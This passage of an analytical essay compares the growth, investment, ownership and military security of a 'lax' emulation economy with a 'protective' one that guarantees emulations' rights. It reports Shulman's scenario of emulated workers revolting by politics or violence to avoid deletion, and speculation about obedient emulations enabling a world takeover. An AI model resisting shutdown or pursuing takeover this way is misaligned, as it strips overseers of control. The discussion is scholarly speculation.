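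Hanson's argument holds once emulations are on the market, and Shulman's holds before then, so much of the answer depends on how soon the first project starts selling. Hanson thought the revenue would be irresistible, even if selling risked more leaks. Shulman thought that a firm would earn more by waiting, and that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands.

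Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about whether copies would stay loyal. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions, and he expected firms to choose people for their sanity and earning power rather than their loyalty. Shulman suggested choosing people with shared aims, testing some copies to destruction, and restarting the rest from saved versions before their values drifted apart. In his later paper on superorganisms, he added that the copies could consent to this. A protective state could use some of these methods with volunteers, but they would be much harder to use if its laws guaranteed a copy's continued existence regardless of what it had agreed to.

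A lead might also be too short to build much. Davidson considers a company that alone has the best AI and owns a trillion dollars' worth of machinery, while the rest of the world owns about 400 trillion. To overtake the rest within nine months, the company would have to double its machinery every month. At one doubling a year, the initial rate that he and Hadshar estimate for robots, it would need almost nine years. He later decided, though, that a company might have much better technology by the time the race began. A small state with a year's lead in emulation would have the same problem, whether it was lax or protective.

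### Revolt in the lax economy

These estimates assume that the lax economy grows without interruption. In a second post, *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines a data centre that runs millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all specialising in the same programming language. When a better language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, and they know the owner is about to shut them down.

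Some emulations might not mind deletion if other copies of them survived, but in this case every copy of Alice would be deleted at once. Shulman thinks the copies might resist through politics or violence, and that many other emulations would join them because they expected the same fate. Owners could prevent a revolt only with very reliable control over what their workers did or wanted. If such control existed, he argues, a state could use equally obedient emulations to take over the world, so Hanson couldn't count on both peaceful evictions and a peaceful balance between countries.

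A protective economy that guaranteed continued existence would give its workers much less reason to revolt. If a revolt destroyed half of the lax economy and growth then resumed at the old rate, the catch-up formula implies that the lax economy would need another year to catch up at a growth gap of 0.67, or another 2.6 years at a gap of 0.27. If growth speeds up with size, losing half its output would also halve the lax economy's growth rate, and a protective economy that was about to be overtaken could pull further ahead permanently.

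## Could a larger lax economy buy out a protective one?

Investors from a much larger lax economy could offer to buy a protective economy's land, power stations and firms. If the lax economy were a hundred times as large, 1 per cent of its yearly output would equal the protective one's entire yearly output. But the owners would have to agree to sell, and their government would usually have to permit the sale.

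### What the money could buy

Even a rich buyer would need time to acquire the world's $400 trillion of productive capital. Davidson notes in the Forethought essay that a company spending $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, could not overtake everyone else by buying capital. A lax economy's budget would grow, though. If its investors started at $1 trillion a year and raised their spending at 50 per cent a year, the lax growth rate in the later stage of the invented example above, they would have spent $400 trillion after about 11 years. If the capital they wanted was growing at the protective rate of 23 per cent, buying all of it would take about 17 years. Both figures assume constant prices, but owners who expected such buyers would demand more.

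A landowner who sells her land for shares in a data centre in the lax economy swaps a slow-growing asset for a fast-growing one. The protective economy loses wealth only if its sellers ask too little or spend what they receive.

A buyer from a lax economy would still have to obey local law. Anyone who bought a data centre in a protective economy would have to give its emulations their days off, unless the buyer closed it and moved the hardware abroad. Energy is a greater worry, because a foreign buyer could export a power station's electricity, and local emulations would have to outbid unprotected ones for it. The government could prevent this by restricting exports.

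Debt gives foreigners more influence over the law. A government might borrow abroad to pay its emulations' guaranteed incomes, and its lenders could demand cuts before they lent again. By 1933, interest took up more than half the revenue of Newfoundland, then a self-governing dominion. Its legislature suspended itself in return for British help, and a commission appointed by London governed for the next fifteen years. A protective government could avoid this danger by keeping its foreign debts small.

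Foreign landowners can gain political power too. Hawaii let foreigners buy land from 1850, and American and European sugar planters became the richest people in the kingdom. Their wealth brought them a lot of influence, but taking over the government also required armed force. In 1887 an armed militia made the king sign a constitution that gave American and European residents the vote and excluded many poorer Hawaiians. Six years later a group of mostly American and European businessmen overthrew his successor, while US marines were ashore in Honolulu.

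A buyer could also try to influence voters. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi quotes the investor Paul Graham's worry that the rich will sway elections or buy up the news media. A lax government could instead offer voters cash to repeal the protections. With an economy a hundred times as large, it could double every protective citizen's income for 1 per cent of its output. Human voters might well accept, since only emulations would lose their rest days. Emulations would be giving up their own protection, so a protective economy would be harder to bribe if they could vote, provided that firms couldn't copy voters on demand.

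### Output and ownership

A country's output and its residents' wealth can grow at different rates. If capital moves freely, residents of the protective economy can invest in the lax one and earn its higher return.

Suppose the protective economy starts with capital of 100 and the lax one with 10. Capital returns 23 per cent a year in the first and 50 per cent in the second, and everyone reinvests all earnings where they made them. The table shows the position after ten years if residents of the protective economy keep all their savings at home, and if they move 30 per cent abroad at the start.

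| After ten years | All savings at home | 30 per cent abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in the protective economy | 997 | 698 |
| Capital in the lax economy | 1,484 | 5,937 |
| Wealth of protective residents | 997 | 5,151 |
| Wealth of lax residents | 1,484 | 1,484 |

The protective economy's residents who invested abroad own more than three-quarters of all capital, although only about a tenth of it is in their own country. But their investment also quadrupled the lax economy at the start, so it overtook the protective one after about two years instead of eight and a half. If the two states fought, the factories these investors funded would be on the lax state's soil, regardless of who owned them.

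An investor who cared only about returns would not leave 70 per cent of her savings at home. Her emulated workers could move abroad as files, and her old equipment wouldn't have to move. Trammell and Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that investors in an economy run by AI could send new investment elsewhere. If an investor with equal holdings in two countries puts all her earnings into one of them, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the other after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, and within a year at 100 per cent.

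Obsolescence would make the outflow worse. Albrecht (2026) points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that fast progress makes last year's machines worth less, and considers a loss of 30 per cent a year plausible for the most advanced AI hardware. The example ignores such losses. Including them would cut the lax return from 50 to 20 per cent and turn the protective return of 23 per cent into a loss of 7 per cent. Nobody would then replace worn-out hardware in the protective economy unless the law kept their savings there.

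A protective state could threaten the places that receive its capital, but it would have to act early. Trammell and Patel recall that in 2010 the United States broke Swiss banking secrecy by threatening a 30 per cent tax on payments to banks that hid American accounts. The threat worked because tax havens have small economies, but a haven that could turn foreign capital into workers might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

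Foreigners' investments in the lax economy are also only as safe as its government allows. In the example, that government could tax foreigners' earnings at up to 54 per cent before they would do better investing at home, or it could seize their assets. French savers had put a large part of their foreign investments into Russia by 1914, and the Bolsheviks repudiated the state's debts in 1918. Zvi objects that Trammell and Patel assume that courts will respect private property on any scale and that humans will remain the main owners. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it odd to imagine such capable machines still governed by the property law of 2025. These objections are weaker for one state's investments in another, since the lax state may want foreign capital and the protective state may hold assets it could seize in return. But the lax state needs foreign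 capital less as it grows.

### Living on emulations' work

Hanson has long expected humans to live this way. In his 1994 essay, he argues that if most people who don't upload own a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, most of them will gain more from those assets than they lose in wages. "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer," he writes. He told MIT IDE that all humans would have to retire but would be rich collectively.

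He attaches three conditions. Lenders must be able to enforce their loans, uploads must compete so hard that a large part of their wages goes to repaying loans, and people must hold varied assets before their wages fall. Many people would not meet the last condition. Trammell and Patel report that 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022 and that the poorest half have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, which contribute nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Hanson suggested letting people sell part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund.

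A state could invest for everyone instead. Norway's oil fund holds only foreign assets and owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. In an interview with Patel, Trammell favoured something similar for poor countries that make neither AI nor its hardware, either through a national fund or through subsidies for citizens to buy shares. Patel worried that most of the gains would go to private companies, which ordinary funds can't invest in. Trammell replied that private companies made up well under 20 per cent of the total value of sizeable American companies, and that he expected it to get easier to buy a share of the whole economy.

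In his Econlib (2016) critique of Hanson's arrangement, Caplan expects emulations to develop a separate identity and turn on humans, including the investors, perhaps with genocide. Humans would contribute nothing to production, own most of the wealth and be vastly outnumbered. Hanson had answered a similar fear in 1994 by asking why short people don't kill all the tall people tonight. He argued that short people know blond people might be next, and that some of their best friends are tall. Foreign shareholders who never meet the emulations working for them would have fewer such friends, and a lax government might find them easy to blame.

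Residents of a protective economy would have one advantage over Hanson's retired humans, because they could employ their own fast emulations to watch over their foreign holdings. A human who reads an annual report may be centuries behind the emulations who wrote it.

Protective residents who invested in the lax economy would earn their returns from practices their own laws forbid. In the example, a lender who paid for one copy there and reinvested all the proceeds in more copies would own the debts of about 148 copies after ten years, all earning the subsistence wage. She could not say that they would have existed anyway. In the table, the lax economy is four times as large when protective residents invest in it, and most of its workers exist because of their money.

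Britain was in a similar position after it abolished slavery in most of its colonies. In 1843 Parliament banned British subjects from buying slaves anywhere in the world but still let them hire slaves from other owners, and the London-based St John d'el Rey company used slave labour in its Brazilian gold mine for decades afterwards. A protective state could close such gaps by banning investment in firms that delete or overwork emulations. Norway's fund had rules against investing in companies involved in serious human rights abuses, but in November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while the government rewrote the rules, partly for fear that they would force the fund to sell its largest technology holdings. A protective economy would be much more tempted to relax its rules, because avoiding lax firms would mean giving up more than half of its return.

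### Who ends up owning most

Over a long period, small differences in saving can matter more than initial wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, modelled a market in which people can insure against every possible event and total output stays within fixed bounds. Among people with equally accurate forecasts, the most patient gradually come to own everything. A patient person with poor forecasts can lose out to a less patient one with better forecasts. The result can fail if people can't insure against some risks, and in a growing economy their tolerance for risk also matters.

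Trammell and Patel apply similar reasoning to an economy that can build its own labour. They expect most wealth to go to those who start out richest, save most, can bind themselves and their heirs to keep saving, and follow something close to the Kelly rule. That rule is to take the amount of risk that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which rules out both betting everything and being too cautious. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson expected selection among uploads to produce roughly this attitude to risk. He also thought that uploads who made copies for their own sake would be numerous at first but would later fall behind in both wealth and population. So the lax economy's freedom to copy doesn't guarantee that its residents will end up owning the most.

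An investor's wealth grows at the rate of return multiplied by the share of earnings she saves. Welfare rules lower the return on capital at home, but she can avoid them by lending abroad. The remaining limit on her wealth is how much she and her government spend.

Norway's government tries to spend about 3 per cent of its oil fund each year. If a protective state did the same with a fund that earned 50 per cent, the fund would grow at 47 per cent. It would halve every 23 years relative to the wealth of a lax investor who earned the same return and spent nothing, but the sum available for welfare would double about every 18 months. The selection argument is correct that the spender's share tends to zero, but at these rates of return the process is slow, and the welfare budget for emulations would rise throughout.

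Economists disagree about whether anyone saves so relentlessly. Alex Imas argued in the interview with Patel that people usually get enough of what money buys, and that rich industrialists have historically ended up building libraries. Trammell answered that a few exceptions would be enough, and that such people already exist, but heirs have squandered their fortunes or foundations have spent them. An emulation who never died and could bind her copies by contract would avoid both problems. Some of these savers might live in the protective economy, and emulations with guaranteed pay could become owners by investing it.

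Albrecht doubts that accumulation can go on forever. Savers keep investing only while the return covers obsolescence and rewards them for waiting. If land or energy brings diminishing returns, the return will eventually fall to that minimum and capital will stop growing. The gap between savers and spenders would then widen much more slowly, and more of the income would go to the owners of land and energy.

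### Scarce land and energy

A slower economy can gain from a faster one if it owns something the faster one needs. Trammell and Patel put the natural-resource share of world income at about 5 per cent. If residents of protective economies own half of those resources, they receive about 2.5 per cent of world income in rents, however little their own factories produce. If world output then grows a hundredfold and the resource share stays at 5 per cent, their rents grow a hundredfold too. Their rents would grow 400-fold if buyers couldn't find substitutes and the share rose to 20 per cent, but would only double if buyers found good substitutes and the share fell to 0.1 per cent.

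Trammell and Patel expect land's share of income to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100 per cent once solar panels and factories fill the Earth. At that stage, residents who had refused to sell their land could receive a large part of the world's income. To do as well, anyone who sold early would have to invest the money in something that grew as fast as the value of the land.

Land in a protective economy is worth less to firms from a lax one than similar land elsewhere, because they can't run unprotected emulations on it. They would pay more for exports such as fuel, ore and electricity, which they could use under their own laws. Exporting fuel and electricity would also raise energy prices at home, and the government would have to raise guaranteed incomes so that emulations could afford to keep running. It could fund this by taxing land and resources, because owners can't move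 them abroad and the tax doesn't discourage building.

Other energy supplies could keep rents down. The Forethought essay notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a lax economy that could build solar collectors in space might never need its neighbour's deserts. Residents also gain nothing from resources they don't own, and according to Trammell and Patel, foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources. A lax state that could neither buy the land nor do without it might try to take it by force.

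### Limits on foreign ownership

Norway restricted foreign ownership before it lost control of its energy. By 1906 foreign investors owned most of the waterfalls then being developed for hydropower, and parliament required foreign buyers to get a licence. Under a 1909 law, private owners of newly licensed waterfalls had to hand them over to the state without compensation after 60 to 80 years. Foreign investors still financed much of Norwegian industry, and public bodies now own about 90% of the country's hydropower.

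Foreigners have found ways around other limits on ownership. Mexico's constitution forbids them to own land near its coasts and borders, so they buy beach houses through bank trusts, which the government permits. China bars foreigners from owning many internet companies, so Alibaba sold foreign investors shares in a Cayman Islands company that had contracts with the Chinese businesses. Those investors receive profits but have little control. In 2011 it emerged that Alibaba had moved its payments business, Alipay, to a company controlled by its founder, and Yahoo, which owned about 40 per cent of Alibaba, could not reverse the transfer. A protective economy could tolerate this kind of workaround, because foreigners would get income without influence over how emulations lived.

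If a protective economy screens purchases one by one, the outcome depends on what its current government wants. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025, citing national security. President Trump allowed the purchase five months later, in exchange for promises of investment and a special share that gave the US government a veto over some of the company's decisions. A buyer from a lax economy could wait for a friendlier government, and help to elect one.

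The economic cost of such rules seems modest. Mistura and Roulet (2019), in *The determinants of foreign direct investment*, estimated that loosening a country's restrictions by 10 per cent would raise the stock of foreign investment there by about 2 per cent. Japan restricted foreign takeovers tightly in the 1950s and 1960s, licensed foreign technology instead, and grew by more than 9 per cent a year. The restrictions may not have helped, but they didn't prevent fast growth.

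A ban on investors from the lax economy might cost a protective emulation economy even less. Investors who could earn 50 per cent at home would have little reason to build factories where they earned 23, so the ban would keep out few new factories. They would mostly want land, energy and existing firms, and the ban would hurt owners who had hoped to sell these at a high price. Stopping residents from investing abroad would cost them far more. In the example, a ban on moving that 30 per cent would leave residents after ten years with a fifth of the wealth they could have had, though the lax economy would also be only a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached.

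## Could a larger lax economy overpower a well-defended one?

A protective economy that refused to sell its land and power stations could still lose them in a war. If two states spend the same share of output on weapons, the one with the larger economy buys more. But weapons last for years, and a fast-growing state has had less time to build up a stock that matches its size. If weapons never wore out, the stock would equal yearly military spending divided by the growth rate. At growth rates of 2 for the lax economy and 1.33 for the protective one, as in the invented example above, the lax state's forces would match the protective state's about seven months after its output did. At the later rates of 0.5 and 0.23, the lag would be almost three years. It would be shorter if old weapons quickly became useless.

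An attacker can rarely conquer a defender with only equal forces. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) measures this balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender's army costs 1 billion and the attacker needs one that costs 3 billion, the ratio is 3.

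The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology or anything else, large enough for complete domination of the world. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* applies the term to a state that can disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. A lax economy could defeat a single protective neighbour without an advantage of either kind.

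Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, criticised the term in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours for combining several different things. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and lost both wars. But emulations would find it harder to outlast an occupier than guerrillas, who can hide in the hills and get food from villages, because whoever controls the data centre can switch emulations off.

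### How much time defence buys

Suppose the lax state can conquer the protective one only with d times its resources, and both spend the same share of output on arms. After the lax economy has caught up, it must keep growing until it is d times as large, which takes a further

ln(d) / (g₁ − g₂)

years, where g₁ − g₂ is the growth gap. If d is 20 and the gap is 0.67 a year, defence delays conquest by about 4.5 years.

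| Required ratio | Gap of 0.67 a year | Gap of 0.27 | Gap of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 years | 4.1 years | 27 years |
| 20 | 4.5 years | 11 years | 75 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 26 years | 173 years |

A fixed ratio only postpones conquest, just as a head start does when growth is steady. The protective state could also spend a larger share of its output on arms than its rival. Spending five times the rival's share would delay conquest by another 2.4 years at a growth gap of 0.67, but would leave less money for making copies. If arms took a tenth of the protective economy's surplus, its growth would fall from 1.33 to 1.2, and the wider gap would shorten every delay by a sixth.

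Economies can avoid much of this cost if defence is cheap. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter attack. A moderate advantage for attack is the worst case for them, because they must arm heavily and any war is large.

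Defence can hold forever only if the ratio an attacker needs keeps rising. If it rises at a rate q, the delay becomes ln(d)/(g₁ − g₂ − q), and the lax state never succeeds if q is at least the growth gap, g₁ − g₂. At a gap of 0.04, the ratio would have to double every 17 years, which better fortifications and sensors might achieve for a while. At 0.67, it would have to double every year, reaching about a million times its original level after twenty years, and it is hard to think of a technology that would do this.

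The protective state could instead make conquest unprofitable. However large the attacker, it can take no more than the defender owns, so a defender who could destroy more than that in return would make attack a bad bargain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a first strike that might destroy the defender's arsenal before anyone can use it. If π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of attacking, then attack pays only when the prize is worth more than

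(I + (1 − π)D) / π

Without the term I, an attacker who risks losing ten times the value of the prize needs a 91 per cent chance of success, and one who risks a hundred times the prize needs 99 per cent. The formula doesn't include the size of either economy, but size could still matter, because a richer attacker can spend more on finding and stopping the defender's weapons. The attacker's leaders may also care less about losing ten cities if they have a thousand.

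### North Korea, the Andamans and the Opium War

Assadi gives North Korea as a case where the threat of retaliation protects a poor state. He puts its output at about a twentieth of South Korea's, but thinks it has far more than a twentieth of the South's influence because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. The economic gap is probably wider than he says, since South Korea's central bank puts the ratio nearer to a sixtieth. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output, yet can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

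The lax economy would take ten years to build a thousandfold advantage at a gap of 0.67. North Korea shows that a tiny economy can survive beside a huge one for decades, but it doesn't show how much weapons contribute to that survival. North Korea didn't test a nuclear weapon until 2006. Before that, it relied on its artillery and on China, whose troops had saved it from defeat in 1950. South Koreans may also not want to pay for rebuilding the North.

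Distance gave the Andamanese, foragers on islands in the Indian Ocean, a strong defensive advantage. Assadi suggests that farming peoples couldn't compete with the most isolated of them until sailors could reach the islands. Britain set up a penal settlement there in 1858, and by 1901 the Great Andamanese had fallen from several thousand people to about 600, mainly because of disease. The people of North Sentinel Island still refuse contact, but they now depend on an Indian law that keeps outsiders away. So new technology can lower the required ratio as well as raise it, though distances in space might be harder to overcome.

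A larger economy can lose a war to a smaller one, as China did to Britain in the Opium War of 1839 to 1842. By Maddison's estimates, China's economy in 1820 was about six times as large as Britain's. Britain began its campaign with about 4,000 soldiers, but its steamships could tow warships up rivers and against the wind. In July 1842 British forces took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut off grain shipments to Beijing. China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars.

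Britain won these concessions without trying to conquer China, which would have taken far more soldiers. An agreement in 1843 also exempted British subjects from Chinese criminal law. A lax state could similarly demand that its firms be free to run emulations in a protective economy under their own rules. It might get this by blockading a few ports or cutting a few power lines, long before it was strong enough to occupy the country.

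But China had no steam navy, while a protective economy would have emulations and most of its rival's other techniques. So the Opium War is a closer parallel for a country that keeps emulations out altogether.

### When both sides spend more

The required ratio can change as armies grow, even if their weapons stay the same. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with a model of a ground invasion. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly along the front. The attacker masses its forces at a few points, but only so many soldiers can usefully fight at each.

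In their example, the front has ten points, one unit of soldiers fills a point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If both sides have equal forces, the model gives these results:

| Total force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

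As both armies grow, the attacker benefits at first because it has more soldiers to send through gaps in the defense, but eventually the defender has enough soldiers to close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have closed its gaps in 1940 with more money, since cost was one reason its fortified Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border.

Once the defender has five units, no attacker can break through, even with 500, because only one unit fits at each point. If real wars worked like this, a protective economy could become safe by reaching a certain size, however far it later fell behind. But the model covers only one round of fighting. An attacker with 500 units could send one wave after another, or bombard the front from far away. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that extra rounds usually wouldn't change the basic pattern, though they haven't studied this in depth.

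They find the same pattern in cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds 50 at random, the attacker can expect to know 25 that the defender has missed. If each side finds 90, the attacker can expect only 9, and if both find all 100, it has none. Fast emulated programmers might let both sides find nearly all the flaws, at least until the next software update added new ones. Defenders also do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could easily happen if both employed copies of the same few brilliant programmers.

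Missiles probably favour the attacker at every scale. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping a missile and the defender fires two at each, 4 per cent get through, which is 4 missiles out of 100 or 400 out of 10,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in each other's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target. A lax economy could therefore hit a protective one with missiles even if it couldn't cross the front, though the protective economy could fire back.

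### Would nuclear retaliation still work?

The same arithmetic shows how rich an attacker must be to stop retaliation. Suppose a protective state has 1,000 missiles. If the lax state fires an average of 4.3 interceptors at each, about one missile would get through. If an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, the lax state must spend 43 times as much on interceptors as the protective state spends on missiles. It could afford this about 5.6 years after catching up at a growth-rate gap of 0.67, or 14 years at a gap of 0.27.

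Nobody has interceptors this good against long-range missiles. The calculation also treats each shot as independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next. Still, the defender can retaliate regardless of relative size only while interceptors work badly or while it can hide its weapons and add decoys cheaply.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that this may change by the mid-2030s. He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making weapons by a factor of ten for a country with a large lead. In the example, interceptors at a tenth of the price would reduce the necessary advantage from 43 to 4.3. The attacker could also afford radar satellites that detect submarine wakes, lasers that detect submarines down to 200 metres, and underwater drones to follow them. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads,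 so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders would be less reluctant to order one.

Pimpale supports his claim of a tenfold fall in costs with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the reduction has to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. One example he gives is star trackers, which satellites use to find their orientation. They can cost over $100,000, though their parts may cost only a few thousand.

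Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani think the ability to retaliate is likely to survive. An attacker would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher at nearly the same moment, and one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The attacker could never rehearse the attack. Defenders can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and playing recordings of submarines underwater. Some command bunkers are 700 metres deep, and British submarines carry letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the government has been destroyed.

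They accept that a state could become vulnerable for a time if a rival's technology improved faster than it could respond. Weapons programmes are slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class missile submarine, which American shipbuilders formally began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. An economy that doubled every 17 months would grow about 200-fold in that time. A protective economy would need its own emulated engineers and shipbuilders to work much faster.

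Analysts also disagree about how much of an enemy's arsenal a first strike has to destroy. Some think that if even a tenth of a large arsenal survived, the retaliation would be so terrible that nobody would dare to attack. Others, including many American planners, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

Pimpale's argument is weaker when both economies use emulations, because it assumes that only the attacker has cheap engineers. A protective economy would have them too, and would fall behind mainly in size. The threat of retaliation would therefore probably still deter an attack for some years after the lax economy caught up. Any prediction for an advantage of a hundredfold or more is guesswork, since North Korea's survival is evidence only about present technology.

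### War between emulations

Emulated commanders could think much faster than their weapons could move. If a missile took 30 minutes to arrive, staff running at a thousand times human speed would experience about three weeks in which to check for a false alarm, negotiate and decide how to respond. Both sides could use such staff, and a protective state's rules on rest would hardly slow its staff down, because a night's sleep would take them about 30 seconds.

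Copies of one skilled pilot could fly every aircraft. A soldier with a recent backup would risk losing only a few hours of memories, so it could be braver than any human. A protective state could offer its volunteers the same backups, so its rules would handicap it less in war than in ordinary work. Assadi suggested on Hear This Idea that, over time, minds good at using force or carrying out cyberattacks might be copied more than others.

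Hanson expects emulated populations to gather in a few enormous cities, which would make them easy to hit. Fast emulations would have good reason to live close together, because a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres by cable, which would feel like 5 seconds to someone running a thousand times faster than a human. If they did gather, a few missiles could destroy much of even a giant lax economy, so a small arsenal might still deter it. The lax state could spread out its data centres, but this would slow communication. The protective state's own citizens would be just as exposed. Backups in deep vaults could save them, but not the hardware they ran on.

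Backups might also weaken deterrence, because leaders who expected to survive a nuclear war as backups in a vault would have less to fear from one. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives a faint hint of how decision-makers might act with no lives at stake. Language models played the leaders of rival states in simulated crises, and opponents backed down after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. But these were models in a game, and emulated leaders would still have human loyalties and much else to lose.

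Stealing emulated minds might give a lax state its clearest military advantage. If its spies stole a copy of an enemy general, it could run her through thousands of simulated battles to learn how she would react. It could also use the torture and restarts that Hanson mentions to extract secrets from her. A protective state's laws would presumably forbid treating a stolen enemy this way. The protective state could defend itself by changing its codes often and choosing some moves at random, so that even a perfect copy of its general couldn't predict them.

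### Striking early

If the protective economy starts out larger, its leaders might consider attacking before they lose their lead. Assadi takes the underlying problem from the political scientist James Fearon. Two states might both prefer a deal to a war, but no court can stop the one that grows stronger from demanding more later. A small lax state could promise to leave its neighbours alone, but they could not hold it to that promise once it had grown a hundred times larger.

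Strong defence would also protect the lax state, though. Suppose the protective economies start out 66 times as large, as in the Australian example, and either side must be 20 times as large as the other to conquer it. At a gap of 0.67, the protective economies would have only 1.8 years to attack, and at 0.27, 4.4 years. After that, neither side could conquer the other for about 9 years at the larger gap, or 22 at the smaller. If the protective economies started out only ten times as large, they could never conquer the lax state.

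A raid on data centres would need a smaller advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how states might sabotage a rival's AI projects by corrupting data, disrupting power or cooling and, in the extreme, attacking many data centres. The same methods would work against emulations. But a raid that destroyed nine-tenths of the lax economy would gain the protective state only as much time as a tenfold head start, about 3.5 years at a gap of 0.67, if growth then resumed. The protective state would have to repeat such raids or occupy the country. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret nuclear weapons programme.

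Past leaders have responded to a rising rival in different ways. In 1914, the German general Helmuth von Moltke wanted war sooner rather than later, partly because he feared Russia would be too strong by 1917, although historians dispute how much this fear contributed to the war. Britain let the United States overtake it peacefully. American leaders didn't attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Winter-Levy says this was partly because they thought the public wouldn't tolerate it.

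A protective state would have another reason to hold back, because its bombs would kill the emulations whose treatment it objected to. A single data centre might run millions of them, and few employers in a lax economy would have paid to back up each worker. But the lax state couldn't count on this restraint. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that even the impression that a rival can locate nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence. The fear of a raid might be similarly destabilising. Before copying emulations without limit, a small state would have good reason to find a powerful ally or build nuclear weapons.

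## Could a slower-growing protected economy keep a lasting share?

No economy can keep doubling forever, because growth takes energy, materials and better techniques, and all three eventually run out. A faster-growing economy pulls further ahead only until they do. How far a protective economy falls behind therefore depends on how many doublings remain and how much its rules slow each one.

### How many doublings are left

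In the Forethought essay, Davidson uses sunlight to show how far output might rise. An economy that captured all of the Sun's energy, rather than the roughly one-billionth that reaches the Earth, could grow about a billionfold, or about 30 doublings, if raw materials didn't run short first.

If a lax and a protective economy start at the same size and grow steadily, but the protective one grows a third more slowly, it will have doubled only 20 times when the lax one has doubled 30 times. The lax economy will then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as large. If the protective economy grows a fraction f more slowly, the lax one will be 2^(30f) times as large after its 30 doublings. The rules in the table come from the invented example above, and their effects on growth are approximate.

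| Growth slower by | Rule with roughly this cost | Doublings made | Lax economy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | One inspector for every 100 workers | 29.7 | 1.23 to 1 |
| 5 per cent | Consent procedure costing 300 per new copy | 28.5 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 per cent | One day off in twelve | 27 | 8 to 1 |
| 17 per cent | One day off in seven | 25 | 32 to 1 |
| 33 per cent | Welfare spending of 4,000 a year | 20 | 1,024 to 1 |
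| 78 per cent | Eight-hour day | 6.7 | 10 million to 1 |

These figures don't depend on how long each doubling takes. Thirty doublings take 42 years at 17 months each, or two and a half years at one month each, but the slower economy ends up equally far behind either way. An economy that began ten times larger could grow 10 per cent more slowly and still be slightly ahead after its rival's thirty doublings.

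Thirty doublings is a low count if we start from the present. People use about 20 trillion watts, and about 174,000 trillion watts of sunlight reach the Earth, so energy use could double 13 times before anyone needs to build collectors in space, which brings the total to 43. Over 43 doublings, if protection slows growth by 1 per cent, the unrestricted economy ends up only 1.35 times as large as the protective one, but if it slows growth by 10 per cent, the unrestricted economy ends up 20 times as large. Using energy more efficiently would add doublings, and shortages of materials would remove some.

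### Catching up after the ceiling

The growth ceiling is the output at which limits on usable energy, matter or technique stop further growth. If each economy has its own resources, the slower one can keep growing after the faster one has stopped. Suppose the lax economy grows at 0.5 a year, the later rate in the example, and reaches its ceiling after 42 years. A protective economy with an equal ceiling gets there about five years later if it grows 10 per cent more slowly, and about 21 years later if it grows a third more slowly. It then produces as much as its rival and still has its welfare rules, provided nobody has conquered it by then.

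If growth speeds up with size, the slower economy falls much further behind but needs less time to catch up. Suppose two economies start at equal size on the accelerating path described earlier, but the protective one gets 1 per cent less growth from each unit of output. When the lax economy has grown a billionfold, the protective one has grown only about a hundredfold, so the lax economy is ten million times larger. Yet the protective economy needs only 1 per cent more time to grow a billionfold, which is about five weeks if the lax economy took ten years.

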